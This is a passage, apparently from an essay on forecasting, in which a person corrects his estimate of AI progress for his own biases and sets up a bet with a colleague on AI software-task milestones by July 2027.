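The choice of 20 is a judgment, and he should make it before doing the calculation. If he starts from 37.5% instead of 30%, his colleague's statement raises his estimate to 46%. Correcting for his own bias has moved him closer to her view, even though she is the one who owns shares.

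He waits until now to write down what he would like to be true. He may want more time for his research, or he may want to be the calm person in an alarmed office, and both would favour a late date. He asks whether he would have accepted his main piece of evidence if it had pointed to 2028, and writes two or three reasons why he could be wrong. He corrects any real mistake this turns up, but if it only makes him uneasy, he leaves the number alone, because he has already adjusted for his record and would be correcting for the same bias twice.

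Finally, he and his colleague look for a disagreement that will be settled soon. She might give an 80% chance that a public model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by July 2027, while he gives 30%. The odds that her picture of AI progress is better than his should rise by a factor of 2.7 if this happens and fall by a factor of 3.5 if it doesn't. They write down their forecasts and give them to someone who disagrees with both of them.
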